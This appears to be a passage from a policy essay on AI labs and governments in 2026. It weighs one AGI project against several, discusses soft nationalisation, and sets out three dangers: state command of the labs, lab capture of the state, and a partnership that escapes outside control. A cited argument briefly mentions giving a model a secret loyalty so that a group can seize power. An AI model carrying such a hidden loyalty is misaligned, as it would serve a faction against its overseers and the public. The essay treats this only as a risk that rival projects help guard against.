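Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disagrees with Aschenbrenner. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would be worse than several because it would concentrate power. It argues that rival projects have the expertise and motive to expose each other's misconduct. They also make it harder to give a model a secret loyalty to one person or group, which could help that person or group seize power. And competing labs have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which gives the rest of the world access to them.

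Forethought also argues that government attention is limited. There is only one president, so officials can work more closely with one project than with each of several. The events of 2026 weaken this argument a little. Officials can meet six companies together and ask them all to sign the same document, which brings several labs closer to the state for about the effort of one.

The essay says it could be wrong if only a single project could have good enough security, or if governments would fail to restrain a race between several companies. It also says that defence contracts let the state get involved without centralising anything, which is true of the contracts signed since 2025. Still, the refusal calculation shows that several labs can be a poor check on a government even if they stay separate.

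Some people describe a middle position, soft nationalisation, in which the government leaves the labs in private hands but gradually gains control of them. It can use contracts, board seats, reviews before release or limits on customers, and take ownership only as a last resort. This describes 2026 better than a Manhattan Project does, because the government reviewed models, restricted who could use two of them and discussed owning shares, but did not take over a lab. The idea's weakness is that almost any regulation could count as a step towards nationalisation, including measures that everyone would want. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cautions that the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it clarifies. It expects total state control to depend on how governments see the risks and on sudden advances in AI.

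### Three different dangers

People who worry about labs and governments becoming closely tied often fear different outcomes, and a remedy for one can make another worse. The state might command the labs, the labs might capture the state, or the two might form a partnership that nobody outside can control.

**The state commands the labs.** In this scenario, officials decide what the models do, and companies obey because refusing would ruin them. Adam Thierer fears something like this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He notes that every big technological revolution brings calls for central political control in the name of safety or shared wealth. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks this outcome is almost inevitable. Wiblin summarises Thompson's view as saying that a company building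 something as powerful as nuclear weapons must accept a subservient position or expect the state to try to destroy it.

Wiblin replies that predicting what powerful governments will do is not a reason to accept it. He adds that a government afraid of private super-weapons would have made rules for the whole industry instead of punishing the lab that had worked with it most closely. That was a fair description of the government's conduct in March 2026. By the autumn the administration had reviews and an accord that covered several labs, so Thompson's prediction looks somewhat better now. It still explains little about why Anthropic in particular was punished.

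The evidence for this danger is dramatic but incomplete, because a court undid most of the measures against Anthropic. The Pentagon still has a narrower power that it can use again. Protecting labs that refuse would help, but it would also strengthen the companies, which the next group of critics fears.

The labs could capture the state, so that companies decide what the government wants. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*, argued that technology deeply embedded in the military must be under the exclusive control of elected and appointed leaders. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, similarly argued that even a clause against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and that this person should answer to voters.

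Luckey is right that such clauses involve political judgments. Wiblin answers that a free country lets people decline work they object to, and cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favour letting AI companies restrict military use as to oppose it. The poll doesn't settle who should decide, but it weakens the claim that the limits go against public opinion. A supplier that declines to sell something also interferes less with the army's decisions than one that tells it what to buy.

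Industry figures telling the army what to buy is closer to what worries Toh and Ayoub. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired a national commission on AI, and Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law in 2021. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army and promised to stay out of most matters affecting the company. The Army Reserve unit that OpenAI's Kevin Weil joined also took in executives from Meta, Palantir and the startup Thinking Machines Lab, who advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies, but their advice could still increase demand for what their employers sell. OpenAI's Greg Brockman backs Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who want to slow AI down.

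Much of this evidence is about Palantir, Anduril and investors rather than the frontier labs. The newer companies also haven't bought more influence than the old contractors by the usual measures. In 2025 Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million on lobbying, compared with $4.4 million for Palantir and $1.7 million for Anduril. And the Pentagon expelled the lab whose model it relied on most, which would be odd if the labs controlled the Pentagon.

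In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) makes a more radical proposal, that the government seize the AI companies, which he describes as a deeply dangerous enterprise embedding itself in the security state. Public ownership would remove the owners' profit motive and their power. It would also give the president direct command of the models, so it is a good answer to capture only for someone who worries much less about the state than about the companies.

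**The partnership escapes outside control.** This can happen without either side dominating the other. Officials get capable models, companies get customers and influence, and both find it convenient to keep the details from Congress, courts and the public. Lawfare argued, in a passage quoted in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that the deeper problem in the Anthropic dispute was that such a negotiation was happening at all, rather than who was right. On this view, a better contract would not be enough, because a legislature should settle these questions in public instead of leaving them to private negotiation.

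There is a good deal of evidence for this danger, though much of it is undramatic. Toh and Ayoub write that Congress often does not receive even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they are safe. Because companies own so much of the technology, the Pentagon itself may lack the data to check how well it works. The framework for reviewing models is also unpublished, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that this leaves other companies, researchers and even US allies guessing. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers were criticising the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" while technology giants pitched ideas to keep federal contracts flowing.

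Semafor suggested an innocent explanation, that the government did not yet have a finished system to hide, and compared the state of AI testing to aviation in the 1920s. That may well have been true in August, but it is a reason to publish a rough draft and improve it, since outside experts could then point out what was missing.

Publishing contract terms and letting independent auditors report to Congress would help against all three dangers, and nobody would first have to decide whether the state or the labs deserve more trust. Some secrecy would still be needed for military operations and the exact tests that models face. But the public currently learns about these relationships mainly when they break down, and would learn much less about a lab and a government that got on well. Anthropic's lawsuits put emails, draft terms and an internal Pentagon memorandum on the record, and journalists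 had to sue for most of the rest.
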